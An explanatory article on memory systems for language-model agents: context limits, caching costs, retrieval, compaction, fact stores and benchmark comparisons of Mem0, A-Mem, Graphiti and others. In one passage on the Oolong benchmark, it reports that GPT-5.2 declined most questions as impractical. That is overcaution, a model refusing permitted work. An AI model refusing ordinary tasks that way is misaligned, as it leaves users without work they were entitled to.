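# Retrieval, summarisation and memory controllers for language-model agents whose evidence exceeds the context window

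## Why agents run out of room, and the parts of a memory system

A memory system for a language-model agent is software that records what the agent has read and done and selects which parts of that record the model reads at each step. Agents need one because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, while a long job, such as tracing a fault through a large codebase or answering questions about ten years of correspondence, can involve far more. Builders mostly use search, summaries, and programs that move text in and out of the model's context, often in combination.

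### Tokens, calls and the agent loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, meaning a single request and the model's answer. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or roughly 400 tokens a page. The window must hold everything the model is to take into account, including its standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request, any documents and the conversation so far. It must also hold the answer.

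An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests. The software around the model, called the harness, runs this loop. It assembles an input and sends it to the model, which replies with a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as searching a folder for an error message. The model only requests the tool. In the scheme that OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes for developers, the application runs it and returns the result with the identifier of the original request. The harness then adds the request and the result to the history and sends the whole history to the model in the next call.

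The harness sends the whole conversation each time because the model keeps nothing between calls. The model's weights do not change while it works, so at the third call it has only the information about the second that the harness has put in the input. Some services store the conversation on their own servers so that the harness doesn't have to upload it again, but the model still has to process all of it at each call. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. With no memory between sessions, it has to rediscover the directory layout every Monday, and it may well retry the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

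### The window, context rot and cost

The simplest harness keeps everything and resends it with each model call. Eventually the history outgrows the context window, the model loses accuracy even though the history still fits, or the calls become too expensive. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

The context window is a hard limit. The strongest models of late 2026 take about a million tokens, or 2,500 pages. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives the same price for GPT-6.2 Astra. That model has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page has the same figures for the previous model. Levytam (2026), in *Google Launches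 Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*, reported a million-token window and a price of $3 for Gemini 4 Neon, the middle model of Google's Gemini 4 family. An agent that adds 5,000 tokens, or about twelve pages, at every step would pass OpenAI's input limit on its 185th call.

Long before that, a model can suffer from context rot, a fall in accuracy as its input grows, even when the needed text is present and fits. Chroma's *Context Rot* report tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found them less reliable on longer inputs, even for simple tasks. Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it has an interest in this finding, and the models date from 2025. Anthropic says its later Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its output with its own notes. No model in Anthropic's list reads more than a million tokens in one call, so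 this claim must be about whole runs, with notes carrying some information from one part to the next. It gives little evidence of how well the model handles a single very long input.

Context rot is probably caused in part by attention, the operation by which a model weighs each token against the others. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the input's length, so an input a thousand times as long has a million times as many pairs. Du calls the effect attentional dilution, meaning that the model spreads a limited capacity over more text and less of it goes to any one passage. This explanation is less precise than the measurements it explains.

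Cost is the limit that people most often underestimate, because it depends on the total number of tokens the harness sends, which can be far larger than the final history. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and adds 5,000 tokens each time. Each call resends the whole history, so the first sends 5,000 tokens, the second 10,000 and the hundredth 500,000. The total is 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 25.25 million tokens. The final history still fits in the window, but the agent has sent about fifty times that many tokens. On Fable 5.2 the input alone would cost $202 at the full price. Oz's *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* gives the general rule that the bill grows with the square of the session's length.

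Prompt caching greatly reduces this cost. The service stores the intermediate results of processing the beginning of an input. When the next call opens with exactly the same text, the service reuses them and charges much less for that part. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists these cache reads at $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price. In the example, 24.75 million of the 25.25 million tokens are repeats, and reading them from the cache costs $4.95. The service must write the other 500,000 to the cache. In Anthropic's rate card for the previous generation, a write costs 1.25 times the input price. If the same ratio holds for Fable 5.2, the writes cost $5 and the whole run costs about $10.

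The table sets out the same run for all three models, counting input only.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | 100 calls without caching | 100 calls with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8 | $0.20 | $202 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | $8 | $0.40 | $345 | $24 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,000,000 | $3 | $0.15 | $76 | $5 |

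GPT-6.2 Astra costs more than its list price suggests because of a surcharge on long inputs. TrustList reports that once an input passes 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates for the whole request, and OpenAI's own page lists the same rule for GPT-6 Astra. In the example, the surcharge applies from call 55 onward. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) entry lists the cached price and no such threshold. Neon's figure will rise slightly because Google Cloud will begin charging for cache writes on January 12, 2027.

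Two limits on caching matter when designing a memory system. First, the cache expires, after five minutes or an hour at Anthropic and after 30 minutes or 12 hours at OpenAI, depending on what the customer pays for. If the agent in the example stops at the end to wait for a person and the cache expires, processing the history again on the next call costs about $5, whereas reading it from the cache would have cost ten cents. Second, the beginning of the input has to stay the same. The results for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so an edit near the top forces the service to reprocess everything after it.

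Trimming the history can therefore cost more than resending all of it. Suppose a builder keeps only the latest 50,000 tokens, dropping the oldest 5,000 at each call. The text now starts differently every time, so the cache is useless, and the last 90 calls send 4.5 million tokens at full price. That costs $36 on Fable 5.2, more than three times as much as resending the entire history with caching. A harness that trims rarely, and a lot at a time, avoids most of this expense. Caching doesn't help with the other two limits, because a cached token still takes up room in the window and the model still has to attend to it.

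### The parts of a memory system

Suppose a tool returns a 300-page incident log, about 120,000 tokens. Instead of adding the whole log to the history, the harness can write it to an external store, which is any place for text outside the window, such as a folder of files, a database or a variable in a running program. The window then holds only a short note with the log's location. The write path is what the system does to evidence at this stage, before anyone asks a question. The system may only save the file, or it may also remove duplicates, add dates or distil several records into one. In Du's example, three notes that a user corrected the date format, on January 5, January 12 and February 1, become the single fact that the user prefers the day before the month.

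To make stored text searchable, most systems cut it into chunks, passages that the software indexes and returns as units. An embedding model, which is a neural network, turns each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that lie close together. When a query comes in, the software embeds it the same way, ranks the chunks by closeness to it, and places the best few in the context window. This is called retrieval, or top-k retrieval when the number of chunks is fixed at k. Some of the chunks close to a query will be distractors, which look relevant but do not help answer the question. Du points out that a search by embedding finds the most similar records but cannot recover what caused what. For a request like "all the failures of this service in the last seven days", an ordinary database with columns for service and date does better.

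In compaction, the harness replaces most of the agent's history with a summary so that the loop can continue. Each round loses some information. Du imagines an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day and has compressed its history three times by the end of the week. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive the first round but be gone after the third. Du advises also keeping the raw records in an external store, so that the summary is never the only copy.

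The memory controller decides what to store, what to fetch and what to drop. It can follow fixed rules, such as fetching the five closest chunks for every question or summarising every twenty turns. These rules are predictable and easy to debug, but they don't adapt to what the task needs. The harness can instead give the model tools for storing and searching and let it choose when to use them, but quality then depends on how well the model follows its instructions. More recently, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models to manage memory. Du reports that these models have learned tactics such as summarising before the window is full, but that training them takes considerable resources.

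Du writes the whole arrangement as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input xₜ, such as a message or a tool result, and has goals gₜ. R retrieves whatever seems relevant to the input from the memory Mₜ. The model π takes the input, the retrieved text and the goals, and produces an action aₜ. Then U updates the memory based on what happened, including the environment's feedback oₜ and any signal of success rₜ. The agent reads from this updated memory at the next step, so one bad write can mislead it for a long time, and its mistaken actions can lead to further bad writes.

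### From retrieval to virtual memory

Neural networks with an external memory date back to at least 2014, but the work that led to present agents starts with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2020. As Du recounts, Lewis and colleagues joined a pre-trained text generator to an embedding-based search component, so that the generator could draw on a collection of documents. RETRO (2022) scaled this approach to a collection of two trillion tokens, and its model of 7.5 billion parameters rivalled one of 175 billion on ten of sixteen benchmarks. Neither system needed retraining when the documents changed. Agents added a store of their own experience. Generative Agents (2023), which simulated a town of 25 characters, logged each observation with a time, an importance score and an embedding.

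A longer window may let a builder include all the evidence, but the model may not use all of it reliably. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), an early study of this problem, found that models used information in the middle of a long input less reliably than information at the beginning or end.

MemGPT appeared in the same year, when the standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens. Its design is based on virtual memory in operating systems. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) describes this mechanism, which lets a program behave as though it had far more memory than the machine contains. The operating system divides the program's memory into pages, typically of four kilobytes, keeps some in physical memory and the rest on disk, and uses a table to track where each page is. When the program tries to use a page that is on disk, the hardware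 raises a page fault, the operating system loads the page, and the program continues. In MemGPT, the context window corresponds to physical memory and the external stores correspond to the disk. The model itself moves text between them by calling tools.

The unlimited memory that builders sometimes claim for these systems applies only to storage. The store, M in Du's notation, can grow for as long as somebody pays for the disk, but the model reads only what R returns, and that has to fit in the window along with everything else. A store of 100 million tokens, about 250,000 pages, is a hundred times the size of the largest windows above. Reading it once would take more than a hundred calls and $800 at Fable 5.2's input price, and the findings of each call would have to be carried forward in condensed form until the last.

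Agent memory also has a weakness that virtual memory does not. A program asks for an exact address, so the hardware always detects a missing page. An agent usually searches its store with only a description of what it wants. If the search misses the right record, no fault occurs, and the model answers from whatever it has. When a single passage settles a question, a good search can make one per cent of the store enough. When the answer rests on a hundred scattered records, the search has to find all of them. Raising k makes that more likely, but it also adds distractors and lengthens the input, which leads to context rot.

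## Deciding whether the evidence has to leave the window

Before choosing an embedding model or a database, a builder has to decide whether the agent needs an external store at all. The alternative is to put the whole record in the context window, which takes almost no code and can't lose details in a write step, because there isn't one. A record of three million tokens is too long for today's models. When the record does fit, a builder can better predict whether the model will answer well from how much of the record the answer depends on, and how that amount changes as the record grows, than from the record's length, which is a poor guide.

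### How the needed evidence grows

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) sort long-input tasks by how the work scales with the length of the input. If a company has 1,000 support tickets, the amount it refunded to a particular customer is in one ticket, and it will still be in one ticket when there are 100,000, so the evidence is constant. The share of tickets that complain about late delivery depends on every ticket, so that evidence is linear and doubles when the tickets double. Listing every two tickets that report the same fault means comparing each ticket with all the others. Going from 1,000 tickets to 2,000 raises the number of pairs from 499,500 to 1,999,000, about four times as many, so the task is quadratic.

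Suppose a store returns the 20 closest of 1,000 tickets for each question. That is enough for the refund question if the search finds the right ticket. The late-delivery question depends on all the tickets, so the model gets only 2 per cent of the evidence. The matching-faults question depends on every pair of tickets, and 20 tickets contain only 190 pairs, or 0.04 per cent of the total.

Constant tasks therefore suit search. In a linear task the model has to read everything, but it can read in small batches and label each ticket, and ordinary code can then count the labels. Code can often use the same labels to do most of a quadratic task, because it can compare half a million pairs of labels almost instantly. Sometimes labels are too coarse, as when two customers describe one fault in different words. A search for similar tickets can then reduce the pairs to a number that the model can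 feasibly read.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 44 on OOLONG, a benchmark on which nearly every line of the input counts towards the answer, with 131,000 tokens in its window. On a quadratic variant, it scored 0.1 with only 32,000 tokens, on a scale that penalises both missing and wrong entries. An agent that could run code and search by keyword scored 38 on OOLONG, slightly worse than plain reading, but 24.7 on the quadratic variant. Recursive language models, which run code that calls the model on pieces of the text, scored up to 76 on that variant.

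Some constant tasks are still hard. On BrowseComp-Plus the model has to piece the answer together from a few documents out of 1,000, and the keyword-search agent got 51 per cent. The difficulty is in finding the documents, since the model may not recognise one as relevant until it has read another.

### What current models can do with a full window

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models reading directly. It tests GPT-5.4 with the full document in context on two benchmarks at six lengths. RULER consists mostly of search tasks, such as finding a number hidden in unrelated text. OOLONG-synth requires finding counts and trends over thousands of short items that the model has to label itself.

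| Input length (tokens) | 10K | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on RULER (%) | 95 | 94 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4 on OOLONG-synth (%) | 72 | 67 | 60 | 54 | 56 | 48 |
| Random guessing on OOLONG-synth (%) | 23 | 23 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 16 |

Each OOLONG score comes from only 30 questions and could be off by nearly ten points, but the decline over the whole range is hard to attribute to chance. The RULER line is flat. Sandlund calls that benchmark largely saturated for leading models, and finding one distinctive fact in a long input does seem to be a solved problem.

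Models have become much better at telling similar passages apart. In the MRCR test, a long conversation contains several near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. According to the news site Aigazine, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 per cent on the second version of this test at a million tokens, while earlier models in the same line scored about 18.5. Models have also improved at following links through a long input, though less evenly. In the GraphWalks test, the input lists the connections in a network. According to the developer blog Agentpedia, reporting on Anthropic's system card of June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it had to name the nodes that point to a given node. When it had to trace outwards from a node step by step, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million.

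The only test under "Long context" in Anthropic's system card for the newer Fable 5.1 is ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 per cent of the hidden tests, in runs of up to the full million tokens. This is good evidence about long coding sessions but weak evidence about counting over a long document, because the agent can write code and keep files as it works.

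So aggregation is the remaining difficulty, at least for models up to GPT-5.4, though the newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 may well do better. The reasons for the failures matter to a builder because some are avoidable. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gave models the correct label for every item, leaving only the selecting and counting. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models could already label items well enough but were bad at keeping track of thousands of labels at once.

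Some models often gave no answer. Gemini 3 Pro used up its output allowance while reasoning on 45 per cent of the 256,000-token inputs and returned nothing. GPT-5.2 declined most questions as impractical. It attempted 32 per cent and got 52.8 per cent of those right, or about 17 per cent of all questions. The older GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent and got about 37 per cent of all questions right. Bertsch and colleagues note that a program could label the items one at a time and add up the results. That works on OOLONG-synth because its items are independent.

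It works less well on their second data set, transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, where players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it an hour later or take it back. An agent built on GPT-5, with keyword search and up to five steps, scored 16 points lower on one episode than GPT-5 reading the transcript directly, and 18 points lower on two.

### A fact store against the whole history

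Many agents mostly get constant questions, such as what a user said about a particular topic. Both designs could work for these, and *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compares them on accuracy and cost. The store used Mem0, an open-source memory framework. A small model, GPT-5-nano, read each conversation in segments of up to 8,000 characters and extracted short, separate facts, which were stored in a database with their embeddings. For each question, the software fetched the 20 closest facts, about 1,000 tokens, and GPT-5-mini answered from them. To test the design without a store, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights, each received the entire conversation with its timestamps. GPT-5-mini also marked the answers, by majority over three votes.

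LongMemEval has 500 conversations of about 100,000 tokens, with questions about details, dates and facts that changed. LoCoMo has ten dialogues of about 16,000 tokens and nearly 2,000 questions. PersonaMem v2, at about 23,000 tokens, tests whether answers stay consistent with a user's habits and preferences.

| Accuracy (%) | Fact store, GPT-5-mini answering | Full history, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
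|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |
| LoCoMo | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |

The store scored 33 and 35 points lower on the two benchmarks of precise recall and 7 points lower on the one about stable preferences. Extraction had reduced each LongMemEval conversation from about 101,600 tokens to 2,900. One question was how many days separated a user's visits to two museum exhibitions. The store recorded only an interest in "art-themed day trips", without the dates, and the model answered zero instead of seven. Another user had gone from two yoga sessions a week to three, but the store still listed two. Better search could not have recovered the museum dates, because extraction had discarded them. Some of the other errors may be due to the search, which returned 20 of roughly 200 facts per conversation.

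GPT-OSS-120B did no better with the full LongMemEval history than GPT-5-mini did with a thousand tokens from the store. A model may therefore be unable to use evidence that fits in its window, and whether the full history or a store works better can depend on the model.

The cost of the store is mostly in building it, at 4.35 cents per conversation, after which each question costs 0.13 cents. Sending the full history costs 2.65 cents for the first question and about 0.36 cents for each later one, if the cache holds and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. These are the totals for one LongMemEval conversation:

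| Questions asked | Fact store | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.045 | $0.027 |
| 5 | $0.050 | $0.041 |
| 10 | $0.057 | $0.059 |
| 20 | $0.070 | $0.095 |

The store becomes cheaper at about the tenth question. This happens at the thirteenth question for a history of 30,000 tokens, and at the ninth for a history of 200,000 or 500,000 tokens.

This threshold depends heavily on the cache. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the same 90 per cent discount on cached tokens and a 25 per cent premium for writing them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On Fable 5.2, a cached token costs a fortieth of the normal price. If the study's model had that ratio and the write premium, the store would pay for itself only after thirty-odd questions. But if the user comes back only once a day, the cache has expired, so each question is charged at full price and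 the store is cheaper from the second one.

The threshold also doesn't account for wrong answers. At the study's prices, using the full history costs less per correct answer on LongMemEval until about the 37th question. After 20 questions, using the store has saved two and a half cents but produced six or seven more wrong answers. That is a bad trade for most products, but Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested only one kind of store, which keeps isolated facts, and they caution against applying the result to others.

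### Will longer windows be enough?

These results partly support the view that external memory is a stopgap. GPT-2 had a window of 1,024 tokens in 2019, and the strongest models now have windows about a thousand times as long. Sandlund lists developers who advertise ten million tokens and one who advertises a hundred million. Models have become good at finding things in long inputs, cached text has become very cheap, and anything built to get round a short window may be useless after the next model release. This has already happened to some extent. A 100,000-token conversation was far too long for the standard GPT-4 of 2023, but GPT-5-mini now answers questions about one better from the full text than from a fact store.

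Cost per call is one reason to move evidence out of the window. At Fable 5.2's $8 for a full window, an assistant that gets one question a day, with no live cache, would spend $2,920 a year on input. Retrieving 5,000 tokens for each question would cost about $15 a year, plus less than a dollar to build the store at GPT-5-nano's rates. The saving is smaller for a busy agent. A hundred calls in quick succession over the same million tokens cost about $30 with caching, against $4 for retrieval, and some builders will pay the difference to avoid missing a record. Long inputs also take longer to process. Mem0's developers reported that their store cut the response time of the slowest answers by 91 per cent on LoCoMo, whose dialogues are fairly short.

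Another reply is that some histories will outgrow any current window. Sandlund puts the US tax code at about three million tokens and the Linux kernel source code at about 300 million. Agents also produce text quickly. One that adds 5,000 tokens every ten seconds fills a million-token window in about half an hour and a hundred-million-token window in a little over two days. Windows would have to grow as fast as the work people give agents, and longer windows encourage people to give agents more.

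The weakness on aggregation is also a reason not to rely on a long window, but it is a poor argument for retrieval, which does worse on the same questions. It favours keeping the text outside the window so that a program can go through all of it in pieces. Of the three reasons, this one is the most likely to become outdated, because it depends on what models can do and not on prices or sizes. The other two would still hold even if a model counted perfectly.

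### A decision procedure

1. Estimate how long the record will be at the end of the job, including everything the agent will add. If it may exceed the window, the agent needs an external store.
2. Write down twenty or so questions that the agent will really get, and mark each as constant, linear or quadratic.
3. For linear and quadratic questions, plan to read the text in pieces and count or compare in code, even if it all fits. GPT-5.4 got more than a quarter of OOLONG-synth wrong at only 10,000 tokens.
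4. For constant questions over a record that fits, start by sending everything, and measure accuracy and cost.
5. Build a store for those questions if the bill or the delay is too high, which is most likely when they arrive too far apart for the cache to survive. Compare its accuracy with the figure from step 4, and keep the original text, because a linear question may come in later.

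## Recording facts and keeping them current

Systems that keep evidence outside the context window differ in what they store. The simplest save every message word for word. Others have a model turn each message into short facts, linked notes or a graph as it arrives, which makes the store easier to search. The choice matters most when a fact changes, because the new message then contradicts something already stored.

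Suppose a user tells an agent on January 10, "I live in Lisbon", and on September 14, "I moved to Oslo two weeks ago." The agent will need to know where the user lives now. Later it may also need to know where the user lived in May, perhaps for a tax form, or when the user moved.

### What happens to the Oslo message

A system that stores text verbatim adds the message to the store with its date and sender, and embeds it for search. It leaves the earlier message about Lisbon unchanged, so nothing is lost. When someone asks a question, the search has to return both messages and the model has to see which is later. If the search returns only the January message, the model will answer "Lisbon" with no sign that anything is missing.

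Mem0's original design does more work in advance. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe two steps. First, a model reads the new message and the reply to it, together with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before, and lists the facts worth keeping. Here that might be "User lives in Oslo". Second, the software fetches the ten stored facts most similar to the new one, and the model picks an operation. It can add the fact, update an existing record with further detail, delete a record that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. Doing nothing is right if the user is only repeating that they live in Oslo. The choice decides which later questions the store can answer:

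| Action on the Oslo message | Store afterwards | Where does the user live now? | Where did the user live in May? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a dated record | Lisbon (January), Oslo (since August 31) | Oslo | Lisbon |
| Adds a record with no date | Lisbon, Oslo | Could be either | Could be either |
| Updates the Lisbon record | Oslo | Oslo | Lost, unless the new wording mentions Lisbon |
| Deletes Lisbon and adds Oslo | Oslo | Oslo | Lost |
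| Ignores the message | Lisbon | Lisbon, which is wrong | Lisbon |

Under the 2025 rules, a move contradicts the old address, so the model should delete Lisbon. Mem0's developers have since abandoned this approach. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key information and that deletion removed facts that mattered later. The new version makes one model call per message instead of two and only adds facts. In a similar example in Mem0's *Platform* guide for customers, a user moves from New York to San Francisco and both cities stay in the store.

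The company reports that its LongMemEval score rose from 67.8 to 94.4, and from 51.1 to 97.0 on questions about time. It also changed the search at the same time, and the answering model now reads nearly 7,000 tokens per question, about four times as many as in the 2025 tests on LoCoMo. The gain therefore can't be credited entirely to keeping old facts. Keeping everything also leaves contradictions to be resolved later. On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of one million and ten million tokens, the new version scored only 35.7 and 32.5 on resolving contradictions.

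### Notes, graphs and tiers

A-Mem keeps the original message and adds to it. Each note holds the text and its timestamp, and a model writes keywords, tags and a short description of the context (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *A-MEM*). The software embeds these together and finds the most similar existing notes, and the model decides which of them to link to the new one. The model may also rewrite the keywords, tags and descriptions of those similar notes, a step called memory evolution. The released code does all this in two model calls per message, according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026). When the Oslo message arrives, the model might change the description of the Lisbon note to "former home". A bad rewrite could mislead a later reader, but the note still contains the user's own words.

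Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the commercial memory service Zep, stores facts as links in a graph and gives them dates. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe what it does with a new message:

1. It saves the raw message with its date.
2. A model reads the message and the four before it and picks out the people, places and things mentioned. The software looks for each of these in the graph, so that "Oslo" does not become two separate places.
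3. The model writes each fact as a link, such as "user lives in Oslo", and works out when it became true. Two weeks before September 14 is August 31.
4. The model compares the new fact with related ones. It finds that "user lives in Lisbon" conflicts, and the software sets that fact's end date to August 31. The fact itself stays in the graph.

Each fact has four dates: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system added it, and when the system marked it as out of date. The first two let the agent say where the user lived in May. The last two show what the store contained at any moment. If the agent sent a parcel to Lisbon on September 7, the dates show that this was the only address it had at the time.

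All this takes more storage and time. Chhikara and colleagues, who work on the competing product Mem0, found that Zep's graph took up more than 600,000 tokens for a conversation of 26,000. They also found that searches made right after a write often failed but worked better hours later. Mem0's graph version, which also marks old facts as invalid instead of removing them, scored 58.1 on questions about time, compared with 55.5 for plain Mem0.

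*Memory OS of AI Agent* (Kang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes MemoryOS, which sorts the history by how much the user returns to each topic. The system keeps the latest seven exchanges in a queue. When the queue is full, the oldest exchange moves to a middle tier, where the software groups exchanges by topic. Each topic has a heat score, which is the sum of the number of times the system has retrieved it, the number of exchanges in it, and a recency term of at most one. Once the score passes five, a model extracts facts and preferences from the topic into a long-term profile. The profile's list of facts holds 100 entries and drops the oldest to make room, so it loses an address the user mentioned once in the first week before it loses last week's lunch order. The middle tier holds up to 200 topics and discards those with the lowest scores, so the original exchange about the address may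 disappear too.

### Accepting real updates and resisting false ones

A memory store should update its record of where a user lives when the user moves, but not when a colleague remarks that the user might like Oslo. Psychologists call the first ability plasticity and the second stability. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) measures both in six memory systems.

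The test has 56 episodes of about 22 sessions each. An episode establishes a fact, such as the owner of a project or the port number of a server, and surrounds it with unrelated conversation and similar-looking facts. It then challenges the fact with a real update, a stale tool output, a value invented by the assistant or a rumour. Some episodes confirm the fact several times beforehand, or remind the system of it just before the new evidence appears. Each episode ends with four questions, for a total of 224. The six kinds of question cover the current value, the previous value, whether the fact changed, who supplied a value, what conflicting value came up, and the order of events. Half of the episodes contain no real update, so a system that always accepts the latest value does badly.

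Each system read the sessions in order, and the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered from what the system retrieved. For comparison, the model also answered from the full episode, from sessions found by plain retrieval, and from only the relevant sessions (the gold evidence). Cognee combines a graph with embedding search, and LangMem is a set of memory tools from LangChain.

| Accuracy (%) | All questions | After a real update | When the old fact should stand | Previous value | Source |
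|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence | 93.3 | – | – | 100 | 75.8 |
| Full context | 88.8 | – | – | 100 | 66.1 |
| A-Mem | 88.4 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 64.5 |
| Cognee | 81.7 | 75.0 | 88.4 | 96 | 64.5 |
| Plain retrieval | 68.3 | – | – | 75 | 64.5 |
| LangMem | 65.2 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 68 | 46.8 |
| Graphiti | 62.5 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 96 | 41.9 |
| MemoryOS | 60.3 | 54.5 | 66.1 | 89 | 33.9 |
| Mem0 | 41.5 | 28.6 | 54.5 | 71 | 17.7 |

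Ding and Wu separate several kinds of error that an overall score hides. Four of them can happen to the user who moved:

- **Missed update.** The store still lists Lisbon after the user has announced the move.
- **Over-updating on weak evidence.** The colleague's remark replaces Lisbon with Oslo before anybody has moved.
- **Overwritten history.** The store has the right current address, but Lisbon is gone.
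- **Lost source.** The store has "Oslo" but no record of whether the user, a colleague or the assistant supplied it.

Graphiti and LangMem have similar overall scores but opposite weaknesses. Graphiti correctly gave the previous value 96 per cent of the time and the current value only 66 per cent, while LangMem scored 68 per cent on previous values and 80 per cent on current ones. Graphiti's approach of dating facts and never deleting them preserved history, as intended, but did not make it good at identifying current values. A-Mem, one of the designs that keep the original text, did about as well as reading the full episode.

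Lost sources were the most consistent failure, and Ding and Wu checked each such error by hand. In six to nine cases per system, the retrieved memory contained the source but the answering model missed it. The number of cases where the retrieved memory lacked the source varied much more, from one for Cognee and two for A-Mem to eleven for Graphiti and twenty for Mem0. Graphiti's figure is surprising because it links every fact to its original message. The likely explanation is that its standard search output contains facts, dates and summaries but not those messages, so the link never reaches the answering model.

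Plain retrieval scored twenty points below full context, even though it keeps every word. It struggled mainly with twelve episodes that split an update across sessions, as when a user says in one conversation that they are leaving Lisbon and names Oslo in another. It answered 29 per cent of those questions correctly, compared with 79 per cent elsewhere. Labelling the sessions with their position in time raised the 29 per cent to only 33. The same model got 90 per cent when given the gold evidence, so the problem was in the search.

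The test is small, and its episodes fit easily in a context window, so A-Mem's score is not evidence about histories of millions of tokens. The top and bottom of the ranking seem fairly stable. In a second set of 40 episodes with new kinds of facts and a different answering model, A-Mem scored 95.5 per cent and Mem0 42.8. Ding and Wu cite Mem0's 2025 design but give no version number, and the add-only version may do better. The order also depends on the task. On LoCoMo, which mostly asks about details of friendly conversations, Chhikara and colleagues reported 48.4 for A-Mem and 66.9 for their own Mem0.

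### The right topic without the facts

Work records are harder for these systems than conversations about hobbies. *IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) tests memory on building projects. In each of its 143 tasks, an agent must answer a final question by querying a digital model of the building and recalling facts that came up only in conversation, such as a correction to a room schedule or the carbon emissions to assume for a material. The facts for each task are scattered over about 28 earlier chat sessions. An answer counts only if it is correct, complete and relevant.

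Without memory, the agent fully answered none of the questions. It got 32.4 per cent with Mem0, the best result, and 21.0 per cent with Graphiti. With a file of notes that a model had written after each session, it got 24.5 per cent if the notes cited the original messages and 17.6 per cent if they did not.

The retrieved memories were usually on the right subject. For Mem0 they were relevant in 90.1 per cent of tasks but contained the key facts in only 49.3 per cent. If a client specifies triple glazing for all north-facing offices except those on the ground floor, a record that reads "offices have triple glazing" will come up in a search about windows but give the wrong answer for the ground floor. Graphiti often spread one specification over several links in its graph, and the search returned only some of them.

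The scores above come from storing both the users' messages and the agent's final answers. Storing only the users' messages raised Mem0's score to 52.4 per cent and that of the notes with citations to 54.4. The test favours this narrower method because Du and colleagues planted facts only in the users' messages, whereas in real work an agent's calculation may also be worth remembering. Mem0's newer version stores the agent's statements with equal weight, and the company reports that this fixed a serious weakness in recalling what the agent had said.

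The agent scored 83.2 per cent when given all the users' messages directly, about 900 tokens per task. Adding its own earlier answers brought the input to about 10,000 tokens and cut the score to 44.1 per cent. That is still above Mem0's 32.4 per cent on the same material, but even a short verbatim history can contain enough clutter to lower the score.

### Extracting facts or keeping the text

Extraction reduces what the model has to read for each question. In the 2025 tests on LoCoMo, Mem0 supplied 1,764 tokens per question and scored 66.9, while the full conversation of 26,031 tokens scored 72.9. Simple retrieval of two short passages of raw text came within six points of Mem0. Losing six points to read about a fifteenth as much text can be worthwhile for a busy assistant that mostly needs to know a user's preferences.

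The drawback is that the extracting model has to guess what people will ask. If the user mentions in passing the name of the bakery below the Lisbon flat, a model looking for important facts will probably skip it. The name will then be missing if the user asks for it a year later, like the museum dates that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's fact store discarded.

The evidence favours keeping the original text and using extracted facts as an index to it. The text takes little storage, roughly 100 kilobytes for a conversation of 26,000 tokens. The extracted facts make searches quick, and the agent can open the original message when a detail matters. In IFCMemoryBench, notes with citations contained the key facts in 43.4 per cent of tasks, against 24.6 per cent for notes without them, which supports this design.

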